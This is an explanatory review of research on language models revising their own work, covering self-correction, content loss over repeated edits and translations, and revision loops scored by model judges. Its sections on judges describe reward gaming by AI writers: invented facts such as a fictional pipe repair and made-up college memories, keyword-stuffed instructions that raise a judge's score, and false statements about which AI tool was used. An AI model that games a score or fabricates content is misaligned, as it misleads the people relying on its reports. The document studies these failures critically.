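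Tao and colleagues also compared revising with simply answering again, repeating each test ten times. On the mathematics questions, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when revising. On questions about the order of events, Claude improved from 53.0% to 54.8%. Tao and colleagues write that no model improved significantly, but their table marks this gain as significant. Two newer models also did slightly worse on mathematics after revising. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

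The explanation that revision without new information is little more than answering again is too strong for mathematics. The question "what is 17 × 24?" contains everything needed to answer it, so a model that answers 418 has made a calculation error. It could catch the error without outside information by dividing 418 by 24, which does not give 17. More computation can therefore help when the model has a good way to check its work.

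### Where a second look does help

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks with this in mind. One was SAT, a logic problem in which the solver has to set a list of variables to true or false so that a whole formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Five models answered and then reviewed their own answers, with no outside feedback:

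| Model | First answer correct | Revised answer correct | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column is the best evidence that the models were checking their first answers. Mistral Large lost about 6% of its right answers when it revised. If it had ignored its first answer and tried again with the same chance of success, it would have lost about two-thirds of them.

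The 2024 survey had already made an exception for favourable tasks like SAT. All five models improved on a set of difficult reasoning problems with open-ended answers, which is a clearer break with the older results. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 80.9% to 82.3%. These gains overturn the general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with several fresh attempts or a majority vote, so their results don't show whether it is the best use of the extra computation.

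On very hard expert questions, the gains look more like second guesses. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% after revision, but it answered only 5.0% of the questions correctly both times. It changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of the questions and wrong answers to right ones on 15.0%.

Revision tended to produce larger gains on the parts of the reasoning test where two language models rated answers as easier for a solver to check, with a correlation of 0.65. Revision is riskier on tasks without a clear right answer. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue for several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

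Models that reason at length before answering often check their work along the way, so a second check has fewer errors to find. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that such models gained little from additional self-correction and took much longer. Gemini 3 Pro's modest gains fit this pattern, as do the small losses of the GPT-5 models. Asking a strong model to revise its answer now seems less harmful than it was with GPT-4, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

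### Resistance to feedback

A model that is told what is wrong doesn't have to find the error itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted flaws in answers and asked models to improve the answers. A larger model dealt with the flaw 86.3% of the time without feedback and 95.6% with it. For a smaller model, the figures were 42.7% and 77.9%. Feedback helped the smaller model more because it had missed more of the flaws on its own.

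Even good feedback does not guarantee that a model will fix its errors. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer to each problem, and often the full solution, and had it explain another model's errors without revealing the answer. The other model then tried again, up to ten times. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then flattened out. On the 2024 AIME, even the best models finished 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached by acting on all the good feedback.

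The researchers then attributed between 62.8% and 100% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors on four tests to resistance, meaning that the model failed to act on clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures cover few cases, since the AIME set has only 30 problems. High confidence, familiarity with the subject and the length of the required reasoning did not explain the resistance. Accuracy improved when the researchers generated 25 answers at a time and discarded any that the model had already tried, but it still fell short of the target.

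This result does not hold for newer models on at least one kind of task. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models up to eight revisions to meet exact rules on word counts, required words and sentence structure. After each round, a program listed every remaining violation. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The other models ranged from 92.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B.

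Poor first drafts do not explain these differences. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than three other small models when all four started from identical drafts. Some models barely responded to the feedback. When the program's feedback was to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical change in length was zero.

Errors in tasks such as meeting a word count are easier to fix than errors in a mathematical proof. "Remove four words" describes the whole repair, while an explanation of why a proof fails still leaves the model to find a correct one. Near-perfect scores on word counts therefore do not show that models can fix their errors on other tasks. *CCTU* (2026) tested how well models use software tools under complicated rules. After detailed feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, every other model corrected less than 60%, and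 OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.6%. Longer reasoning helped some models and hurt others, possibly because the latter spent the extra time building on a wrong approach.

Repeated drafts are a sign that further revision is less likely to succeed. In the word-count tests, Jiang and colleagues compared runs that had still failed after four revisions. After adjusting for how far each draft was from its target, they estimated that the odds of later success for a run whose drafts were all repeats were about one-twentieth of those for a run with no repeats. Repetition may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause, but it is still a good reason to stop the loop.

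## Does repeated editing preserve what the seed said?

Most of what an essay or a set of accounts says should survive an edit, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem has to change. The person who requested the edit may never check the parts they did not ask about. A single revision by a model can change an author's argument, and a long series of edits can do far more damage, though how much depends heavily on what the edits are.

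### One revision of a student essay

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares how models and university students revised the same 86 essays. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as newspaper opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise.

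The models worked under five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar without changing the content, complete the essay, or expand on its ideas.

The researchers then plotted the embedding of each essay before and after revision. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no student essay. Instructions to complete or expand an essay caused the largest shifts, as expected, since they call for new material. But instructions to fix grammar or make minimal edits also caused large shifts.

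The shared direction matters for loops because changes in the same direction add up over many rounds, while random changes partly cancel out. But this experiment had only one round, so it can't show whether a second revision would move the essays further in that direction.

Some of the shift was in style. Even under the minimal instruction, the models removed 31–56% of the pronouns and used 40–87% more adjectives, which made the essays more formal and less personal. The researchers also argue that the models pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. The embedding plots alone are weak evidence for that claim because embeddings reflect style as well as content. Individual examples are more convincing.

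In one of these, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Given the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's premise but keeps the conclusion, so the argument no longer makes sense. Claude also deleted "perhaps" and turned the student's doubt about the cars into a question of timing by adding that America would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

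The expert comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model with the grammar instruction received conflicting guidance and may have added some of the content to follow the comments. But the comments can't explain the whole effect, because the models changed emotional language even more without them. All three models were also small or inexpensive, and stronger models may edit more carefully.

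In a separate experiment from the same paper, 100 people wrote new essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini to use as they liked. Among those who used it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. But participants decided how much to use the model, and people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more. The study also concerns writing with a model's help, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a model edits an essay that already takes a side.

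### Twenty edits that should cancel out

DELEGATE-52, the benchmark by Laban and colleagues, tests much longer series of edits. One of its documents is a non-profit's accounting ledger. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense type, and the second is to merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. The next pair of edits starts from whatever the model produced, errors included. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits, which the researchers call interactions.

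Each edit happens in a new session, where the model sees the current files and one instruction but no earlier versions. This is close to a memoryless loop, except that the instruction changes each time. The prompt also includes 8,000–12,000 tokens of related documents that the model does not need.

The benchmark has 310 such set-ups in 52 fields, from crystallography to recipes. The researchers tested 19 models, and these are some of the average scores, where 100 means that the original content is intact:

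| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. Short tests poorly predicted the results of long ones. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but finished 16 points apart.

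Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did modestly better with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by an average of six points. GPT-5.2 lost the least, dropping from 66.1 to 63.4, while GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. The models could have edited files with code instead of writing them out again, but they often wrote them out by hand anyway. They also had to process two to five times as much input. The tool set-up was basic, so a well-designed editing system might not fail in the same way.

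**Document size.** The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 versions of the same documents at six lengths, without the irrelevant files. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. The researchers tested only five fields, whose documents were lists that they could easily shorten.

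In the main test, removing irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

Reversible edits test for collateral damage, or harm to content that should have survived. They do not test improvement, since a model that made a recipe clearer along the way could not gain points for it and might lose some. A high score also doesn't prove that the model did the first edit of each pair well, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. When Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check a sample of the edits, 16.7% were graded as carrying out only part of the instruction.

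Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure task success or user satisfaction. The notes add that commercial products can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the benchmark did not test any such product.

There appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the paper came out in April 2026. Later models probably do better, since scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The closest recent evidence comes from *WordEval* (2026), a test of editing Microsoft Word files. Claude Opus 5 produced 59 files that opened properly but contained errors. The main fault was a wrong setting or structure (such as the wrong numbering format for footnotes) in 43 of these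 files, a change in the wrong place in only four, and an unrequested change in one.

This suggests that a strong model may now damage the rest of a document less often than it gets the requested edit wrong. But each faulty file received only one label, so some could also contain collateral damage. The breakdown also doesn't show how errors would build up over 20 edits.

### Why the loss slows down

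Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 both kept more of a document's content after ten round trips than their first-trip losses would predict. Gemini kept 96.8% after one trip. If every trip preserved that same share of the remaining content, 0.968¹⁰, or 72%, would be left after ten, but 80.9% remained. Kimi kept 91.1% after one trip, which would leave 0.911¹⁰, or 39%, after ten, but 64.1% remained.

One likely reason is that the edits start to repeat. Each document had five to ten pairs of edits, and most had fewer than ten, so later round trips often reused earlier pairs. Laban and colleagues tested this by running the same pair ten times in a row. GPT-5.4 then finished with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it cycled through different pairs on the same documents. (The paper's text gives the final score as 88.5, but its table lists 88.5 as the score after 16 edits.) With a single repeated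 pair, the model lost six points on the first trip and seven more over the next nine.

An edit therefore seems to do most of its damage the first time. If a model splits a ledger by category and loses the entries that fit no category, it has none left to lose on a second split. Gemini's scores in the main test fit this explanation. It kept about 97% of the remaining content on each of the first six trips and about 99% on each of the last four, by which time many documents had run out of new edits.

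The average's decline can also slow even when each document keeps losing content at a constant rate. If three quarters of the documents never lost anything and the rest lost 12.8% of their remaining content on every trip, the average would be 96.8% after one trip and 81% after ten, almost exactly Gemini's scores. The decline would slow because the fragile documents would have less left to lose after each trip.

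The real losses were also uneven. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. Only 38.1% of Gemini's runs had one, but these failures accounted for 86% of all the content it lost. Other documents had little damage, so few runs declined as smoothly as the averages did.

These explanations can both be true, and the published averages can't separate them. A test with ten different edits for every document would remove the repetition. Laban and colleagues expect it to show greater losses than their main experiment.

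The loss slows but does not stop. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits by repeating the existing ones, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 edits to 58.7 after 100. A loop can therefore keep losing content even when the edits only repeat earlier kinds.

Checking the document after the first few rounds may miss the one bad edit, which could come in round eight. Watching the length won't reliably catch it either. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the weakest models' losses, but only 22–27% of the losses for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the damage by those two was to content that was still there but wrong, like the wrong day in the landlord's notice.

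### A hundred translations

Smaller models can lose almost all of a text's original content when they translate it repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Llama 3.1 8B did this through Thai with a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10, the story was about a bus that had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By round 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion.

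Most of these changes are individually small. A loose translation can turn "slab" into "rock", and later rounds can translate "rock" accurately and still pass on the mistake.

To measure the loss, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each version into separate facts and check them against the original. On news articles, Llama's factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. The researchers suggest this is because French is more similar to English and more common in the training data.

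In the most complicated chains, each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German. The original supported only 5.4% of the facts in the new version by round 10, and 4% by round 100. This loss also slowed sharply, but only because almost nothing accurate was left.

Translation replaces every word, which most revision does not. In a test closer to revision, the researchers told models to rephrase 30 news articles while preserving each text's full meaning. Accuracy declined there too, and had not clearly levelled off by round 100.

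One test by Mohamed and colleagues suggests that distortion need not keep growing, though they call it unavoidable. When Llama translated through French at a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify details also preserved more of the facts. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they are far smaller and weaker than the best current systems.

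### When the facts survive but the certainty changes

A revision can keep every fact and still change how sure the author sounds. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of models write business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. A manager model could send work back for revision up to twice in one kind of team, but in the other it could comment but not demand changes.

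The writer revised its report in 31 of the 43 runs where the manager had this power. On average, the second draft was 38 words longer than the first and had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 words, such as "may" and "could". The typical second draft kept 88% of the first, so the writer mostly kept the text and softened or qualified its claims.

The added length appears only in comparisons between drafts of the same report. The final reports from the two kinds of team were about equally long, at 1,046 and 1,036 words. But teams whose manager could demand revisions still hedged more, with 5.03 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 3.30 in the others. The two kinds of team had hedged about equally before any revision, which is good evidence that the revisions caused the difference.

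Of the 86 final reports, 85 gave every listed specification correctly, so a check of the facts alone would have found almost nothing wrong. But readers of the revised reports would be less sure of the conclusions.

More hedging can reflect either evasion or honest caution, and a count of hedging words cannot distinguish the two. A conclusion based on a handful of customer reviews, for example, may well need hedging. Agachan and colleagues think the writer was giving in to criticism instead of rethinking its analysis, and judge models rated the more hedged reports as less concise.

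Revision can also remove hedges, as when Claude Haiku cut the student's "perhaps". The type of request may explain the difference, since criticism of an analysis gives a model a reason to be cautious, while a request for tidier prose does not. Either change can affect what readers do. If a landlord's notice says the water "may" be off on Tuesday, some tenants will not fill a kettle beforehand.

### Why did the abstracts keep their meaning?

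These losses seem hard to square with the scientific abstracts that GPT-5.5 revised ten times, which scored a perfect 5.0 for technical fidelity. But the experiments asked for very different things:

| | Abstracts | DELEGATE-52 | Translation chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Preserve all content and leave good sentences alone | Restructure the document, then undo the change | Translate and preserve all meaning |
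| Length | One paragraph | 2,000–5,000 tokens, plus irrelevant files | 100–200 words |
| Amount of editing | Ten rounds, with few changes after the third | 20 substantial edits | 100 translations there and back |
| Measure | A model's rating from 1 to 5 | A program's comparison with the original | A model's check of each fact |

The most important difference is probably the size of the edits. The abstracts soon stopped changing, so ten rounds amounted to two or three light edits, whereas every instruction in DELEGATE-52 required a substantial change. The benchmark's results also suggest that size matters, because edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging files, tended to cause more damage than local changes to the text.

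*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) supports this explanation. When models passed information along a chain, a strong model told to relay it faithfully lost almost nothing. Even in free prose, the least stable format, it lost only 0.4 points over six steps. The paper concludes that severe losses require either a weak model or a task that transforms the content, and the translation chains had both.

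Telling the model to preserve the meaning is not enough by itself. The translation prompt did this and the meaning still changed, and the grammar instruction did not protect the student's argument. The abstract prompt also discouraged needless changes, which gave the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

Length probably also explains some of the difference, since an abstract is much shorter than even the 1,000-token documents on which GPT-5.4 scored 91.4. But that score still means a loss of nearly 9%, so sufficiently demanding edits can damage short documents too.

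The measures also differ in how much they can detect. Model judges have weaknesses, so the one that gave the abstracts 5.0 may have missed a changed number or a stronger claim. It is much less likely to have missed losses as large as those in DELEGATE-52, because the abstracts kept most of their original wording.

A better comparison would use the same documents and the same measure for both kinds of editing. GPT-5.5 could revise the DELEGATE-52 documents for ten rounds with the abstract prompt, and the benchmark's programs could check whether the ledger entries and recipe quantities had survived. If they had, the light editing would be the likely reason. An ordinary request to "improve this" falls between the two experiments, since it neither requires a model to restructure the document nor tells it to leave good sentences alone.

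## What happens when a model judges the revisions?

In many revision loops, a model scores each version and writes a critique for the next round. The loop then optimizes for a higher score, which helps only as long as a higher score means a better text. The score can become a less reliable measure of quality once the writer starts responding to the judge.

### How a score can rise without the quality

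Suppose the landlord has one model rewrite the notice about the water while another scores each version out of 10 for clarity, warmth and completeness. The score is a proxy for whether tenants will be ready on Tuesday. The two can part like this:

1. The landlord's criteria leave things out. They don't mention length, and the judge has no way to check facts.
2. The judge gives the seed a 6 and complains that it gives no reason for the outage.
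3. The writer adds that engineers are replacing a pipe. It has made this up, but the judge can't tell, and raises the score to 8.
4. The judge asks for more warmth. The writer adds an apology and a thank-you, and the score reaches 9.

The notice to tenants is now longer and contains a false explanation. This is in-context reward hacking, in which the score rises but quality does not improve. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, because the writer only made the changes requested in the critique.

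Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the proxy score with real quality. If S(t) is the score of version t and Q(t) is its real quality on the same scale, then

gap(t) = S(t) − Q(t)

The clearest warning sign is a round in which the judge's score (S) rises and quality (Q) falls, though a rise in S with no change in Q is also a failure. A gap between S and Q does no harm if the judge gives every version two points too many, because it still ranks them correctly and a loop that raises S also raises Q. The gap becomes harmful when the judge overrates a particular kind of text that the writer can easily produce.

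*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system that looks for defects and explains them. A loop repeatedly revised the system's instructions to raise a judge's score for the explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. According to the paper, the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the revised instructions required every explanation to be wrapped in a fixed preamble full of them. Because the system reuses its instructions, this change affected every later answer, whereas a bad revision of an essay affects only that essay.

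A judge can also do harm when it hasn't seen the requirements the text must meet. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise answers that had to meet constraints a program could check. The first answers met 84% of the constraints. Revising on feedback from a judge that had not seen the task lowered this to 70%, and the loss grew with each round. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%.

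Few people would hide the whole task from a judge, but in an exploratory test, a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that saw none of the task. A judge that reads the landlord's notice without knowing about the 30-word limit is in a similar position.

### The essay experiment

In 2024, Pan and colleagues ran the founding experiment on reward hacking in self-revision. They had a model rewrite 23 human-written personal essays for college applications five times each. Between rewrites, the same model judged the essay under a different prompt. It wrote feedback and gave scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, plus an overall score. The model had the rubric in both roles.

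Two other sets of scores served as a comparison. The same model scored the essays again outside the loop, seeing one essay at a time without the earlier conversation. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities. Each essay got scores from three of them, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, the judge inside the loop and the human raters gave the seed essays roughly similar scores. The judge then gave the rewritten essays much higher scores, which stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it judged outside the loop, so using a model as the judge does not explain the gap by itself.

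The judge and the raters agreed strongly only on conventions, where both saw steady improvement. On depth, details and style, the raters either saw improvement stop after one round or saw the writing get worse. An error in conventions, such as a missing comma, is easy to see and has an agreed fix, but a writer asked for "more depth" has to guess what a reader would find deep.

One published example shows what can be lost through such a guess. A student wrote about leading a choral speaking team and closed with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The judge kept asking for deeper reflection. The fourth rewrite dropped the joke and ended with several sentences about a "leadership philosophy". The judge's score for style, which the rubric describes as the writer's voice, rose from 8 to 9.

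The scores in the same example were noisy. In the third round, the writer returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the essay's score for detail from 9 to 7.

### Why the shared conversation mattered

Pan and colleagues let the writer and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores rose clearly above the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant.

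The researchers suggest that a writer and a judge running on the same model misread the rubric in the same ways. As the shared conversation grows, the opening instructions that separate the two roles also make up a smaller share of each one's context. The text then moves towards something that both wrongly rate as good.

If the essays had come to exploit a weakness in how GPT-3.5 scores writing, GPT-3.5 should have overrated them outside the loop too, but it did not. At least part of the inflation must therefore come from the conversation. For instance, a judge that has requested vivid detail may raise the score because the revision followed its request, which a reader who sees only the essay would not do.

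But the conversation can't fully explain the inflated scores either. When the judge was given three rounds and the writer only one, the judge's context also showed that the writer had followed the judge's requests, yet the scores were not significantly inflated. Each combination had only 23 essays, so the test could have missed a real gap.

The result still suggests an easy precaution for someone building a loop: having a fresh copy of the judge score the versions without the conversation in its context. Like a human rater, the fresh judge needs the seed and the original request to detect losses such as the student's joke.

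The effect was weaker when GPT-4 played both roles. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in later versions instead of falling. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to the problem, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence. Both models are now very old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

Better human scores did not always mean that an essay served its purpose. One seed gave general advice about happiness, and the feedback from GPT-4 as judge was to add personal anecdotes. GPT-4 as writer then added a fictional lonely semester during "my college years", although most college applicants have not yet attended college. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The next rewrite added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and received 10 out of 10 from the judge on every rubric item.

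An application essay is supposed to tell a college about the applicant, so made-up memories defeat its purpose. The rubric did not cover whether the stories were true. The human raters could not have known either, since they saw neither the seed nor the applicant, so their score was also a proxy in this respect.

### A judge for web pages

The Anthropic engineer whose planner turned a one-sentence request into 16 features also built a loop for designing web pages. One copy of Claude wrote the page and another judged it. The engineer separated the roles because models tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate judge is also lenient at first, but the engineer found it much easier to make a judge sceptical than to make a writer critical of its own work.

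The judge scored each page on four criteria:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and stock patterns.
- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of headings are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether people can work out what the page does and complete their tasks.

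The first two counted for more, since Claude already did well on the others. The engineer calibrated the judge with examples that included detailed score breakdowns, which brought its judgements closer to the engineer's taste and reduced score drift between rounds. However, agreement on a few examples may not carry over to new work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

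Each run lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. The judge opened the live page in a browser and explored it before writing a critique. The writer then either refined the design or started again in another style.

Scores rose and then levelled off below the maximum. Later pages were generally better and more complex, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run. The account does not give the judge's scores for those pages. If the judge also rated the middle page highest, keeping the best-scoring version would preserve the page the engineer preferred. If it rated the last page highest, its ratings had diverged from the engineer's preferences despite the calibration.

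The writer could read the criteria, so their wording influenced the pages directly. A phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look. Even the first pages, written before any critique, were noticeably better than pages from a model without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving the writer the criteria rather than from the judge's critiques.

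The most striking run began with a request for a Dutch art museum's website. By round nine, the loop had produced a polished, dark landing page. In round ten, the writer discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor and paintings on the walls, where visitors move between galleries through doorways. The engineer had never seen such a leap from a single attempt.

Whether the new site was better depends on its purpose. Someone exploring the collection might love it, while someone checking whether the museum opens on Mondays might prefer the page from round nine. The criteria favoured originality over functionality, so a high score would not show that the new site was better.

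This is one engineer's account, without published scores or blind comparisons. The same person wrote the criteria, calibrated the judge and decided which pages were good.

### Data science projects with a rubric

A much larger study uses recent models and publishes its scores. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, gave seven models an assignment from a third-year statistics course. Each model had to find a dataset, analyse it with code and report the findings in a short paper. A program then ran the whole project from scratch, and a second model graded it on a 26-item rubric that the writing model could also read. The writing model received the error report and the grader's comments, revised the project, and revised it again after a second grading.

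Each model ran three times with every grader, including itself, for a total of 147 runs and 294 revision rounds. The average score rose from 59% to 76%. The first revision added 13 points and the second added 5 (figures are rounded).

The gain was not confined to the grader inside the loop. Alexander had the other models score the submissions too, and compared three ways of spending the extra effort: revising twice with feedback, revising twice without it, and working in one long session with the same total budget. These are average scores from the six models other than the writer:

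| Writer | First version | Two revisions, no feedback | Two revisions, with feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| All writers | 58 | 65 | 73 | 63 |

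Across all writers, nearly half of the 15-point gain appeared without any feedback. Writers other than Haiku 4.5 averaged 78% with feedback and 74% without it. Haiku gained more with feedback because many of its projects used invented data, which scores zero under the rubric, and the graders pointed this out. The condition without feedback also removed the program's error report, so the table can't separate the effect of the report from that of the grader's advice.

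In 3,564 cases, a rubric item scored below its maximum and the writer had a chance to improve it. The writer changed a related file in 76% of these cases. When it did, the item's score rose 47% of the time, fell 6% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. These figures are only a rough guide to whether the edits worked, because one file can bear on many items. For example, if the introduction and results are in the same file, rewriting only the introduction still counts as changing a file related to the results.

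The scores were also noisy. When the same grader scored the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the score changes between rounds were no larger than the grader's own variation.

Meanwhile the papers grew, from a median of about 3,600 words to 3,900 and then 4,300. Of the 294 revisions, 214 started from a working project, and 26 of those (12%) broke it. In 24 of the 26, the writer ran out of time or tool calls before it had finished. Keeping the last working version would guard against this.

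One rubric item awards marks for a statement about which AI tools the author used. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned 81% of these marks at first and all of them by the end. Yet all 21 of its final statements falsely named Anthropic, and none named DeepSeek. The model may not have been able to identify its maker, and the graders had no way to check.

Alexander also planted seven faults, one at a time, in a good submission that averaged 95%. Invented data lowered the average to 14%, but a wrong main finding in the headline only lowered it to 92%, and removing an adjustment that the paper still claimed to make lowered it to 90%. A project can therefore get almost full marks while reporting the wrong result. Alexander acknowledges that the writers may have been targeting the rubric instead of improving the work.

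### Economics papers

*HLER* is a system that takes an economics paper from dataset to finished manuscript. A person chooses the research question from a list that a model has proposed. The system then runs the analysis, writes the paper and reviews it, and the review can trigger further analysis and rewriting. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, report the reviewer's average scores out of 10 for 12 completed runs:

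| Criterion | First draft | Final draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.3 | 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Identification (whether the design supports causal claims) | 4.1 | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 6.1 | +0.7 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.8 | +0.7 |
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.5 | +0.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the writer and the reviewer, and Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this makes the evaluation circular. But clarity rose seven times as much as novelty, which makes sense if the scores follow real changes. Rewriting can make a paper clearer, but the research question was fixed before the loop began. Identification scores plausibly rose because reviewers asked for extra robustness checks in 10 of the 12 runs and the system could carry them out.

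The rise in the data quality score is harder to explain, because the revision loop re-ran analyses and rewrote text but had no step for collecting new data. The reviewer may have been scoring how well the paper described its data. If so, a writer could raise the score by improving the description alone.

### Better work, or a better match to the grader?

A higher score from a model reviewer can reflect either a better paper or only cosmetic changes. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored papers 0.30 to 0.36 points higher after revisions based on model reviews. But *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that purely cosmetic rewriting can also raise such scores. Distinguishing real improvement from cosmetic change requires a judge that played no part in the revision loop.

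In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model revised 30 machine-learning papers, most of them rejected by a conference, over five rounds. It could change the code and run new experiments. A model reviewer read each version with no memory of earlier drafts or scores, and its comments guided the next round. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best version of each paper. The average score from Stanford Reviewer, a separate system whose comments the revising model never saw, rose from 5.50 to 6.15.

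The outside gain was a little over half the inside gain. The papers may have partly improved and partly adapted to the reviewer, but the difference could also arise if Stanford Reviewer spreads its scores over a narrower range. Both gains are probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even when nothing improved. Stanford Reviewer did not score the papers that the model revised without a reviewer, so we can't tell from its scores how much the guidance added.

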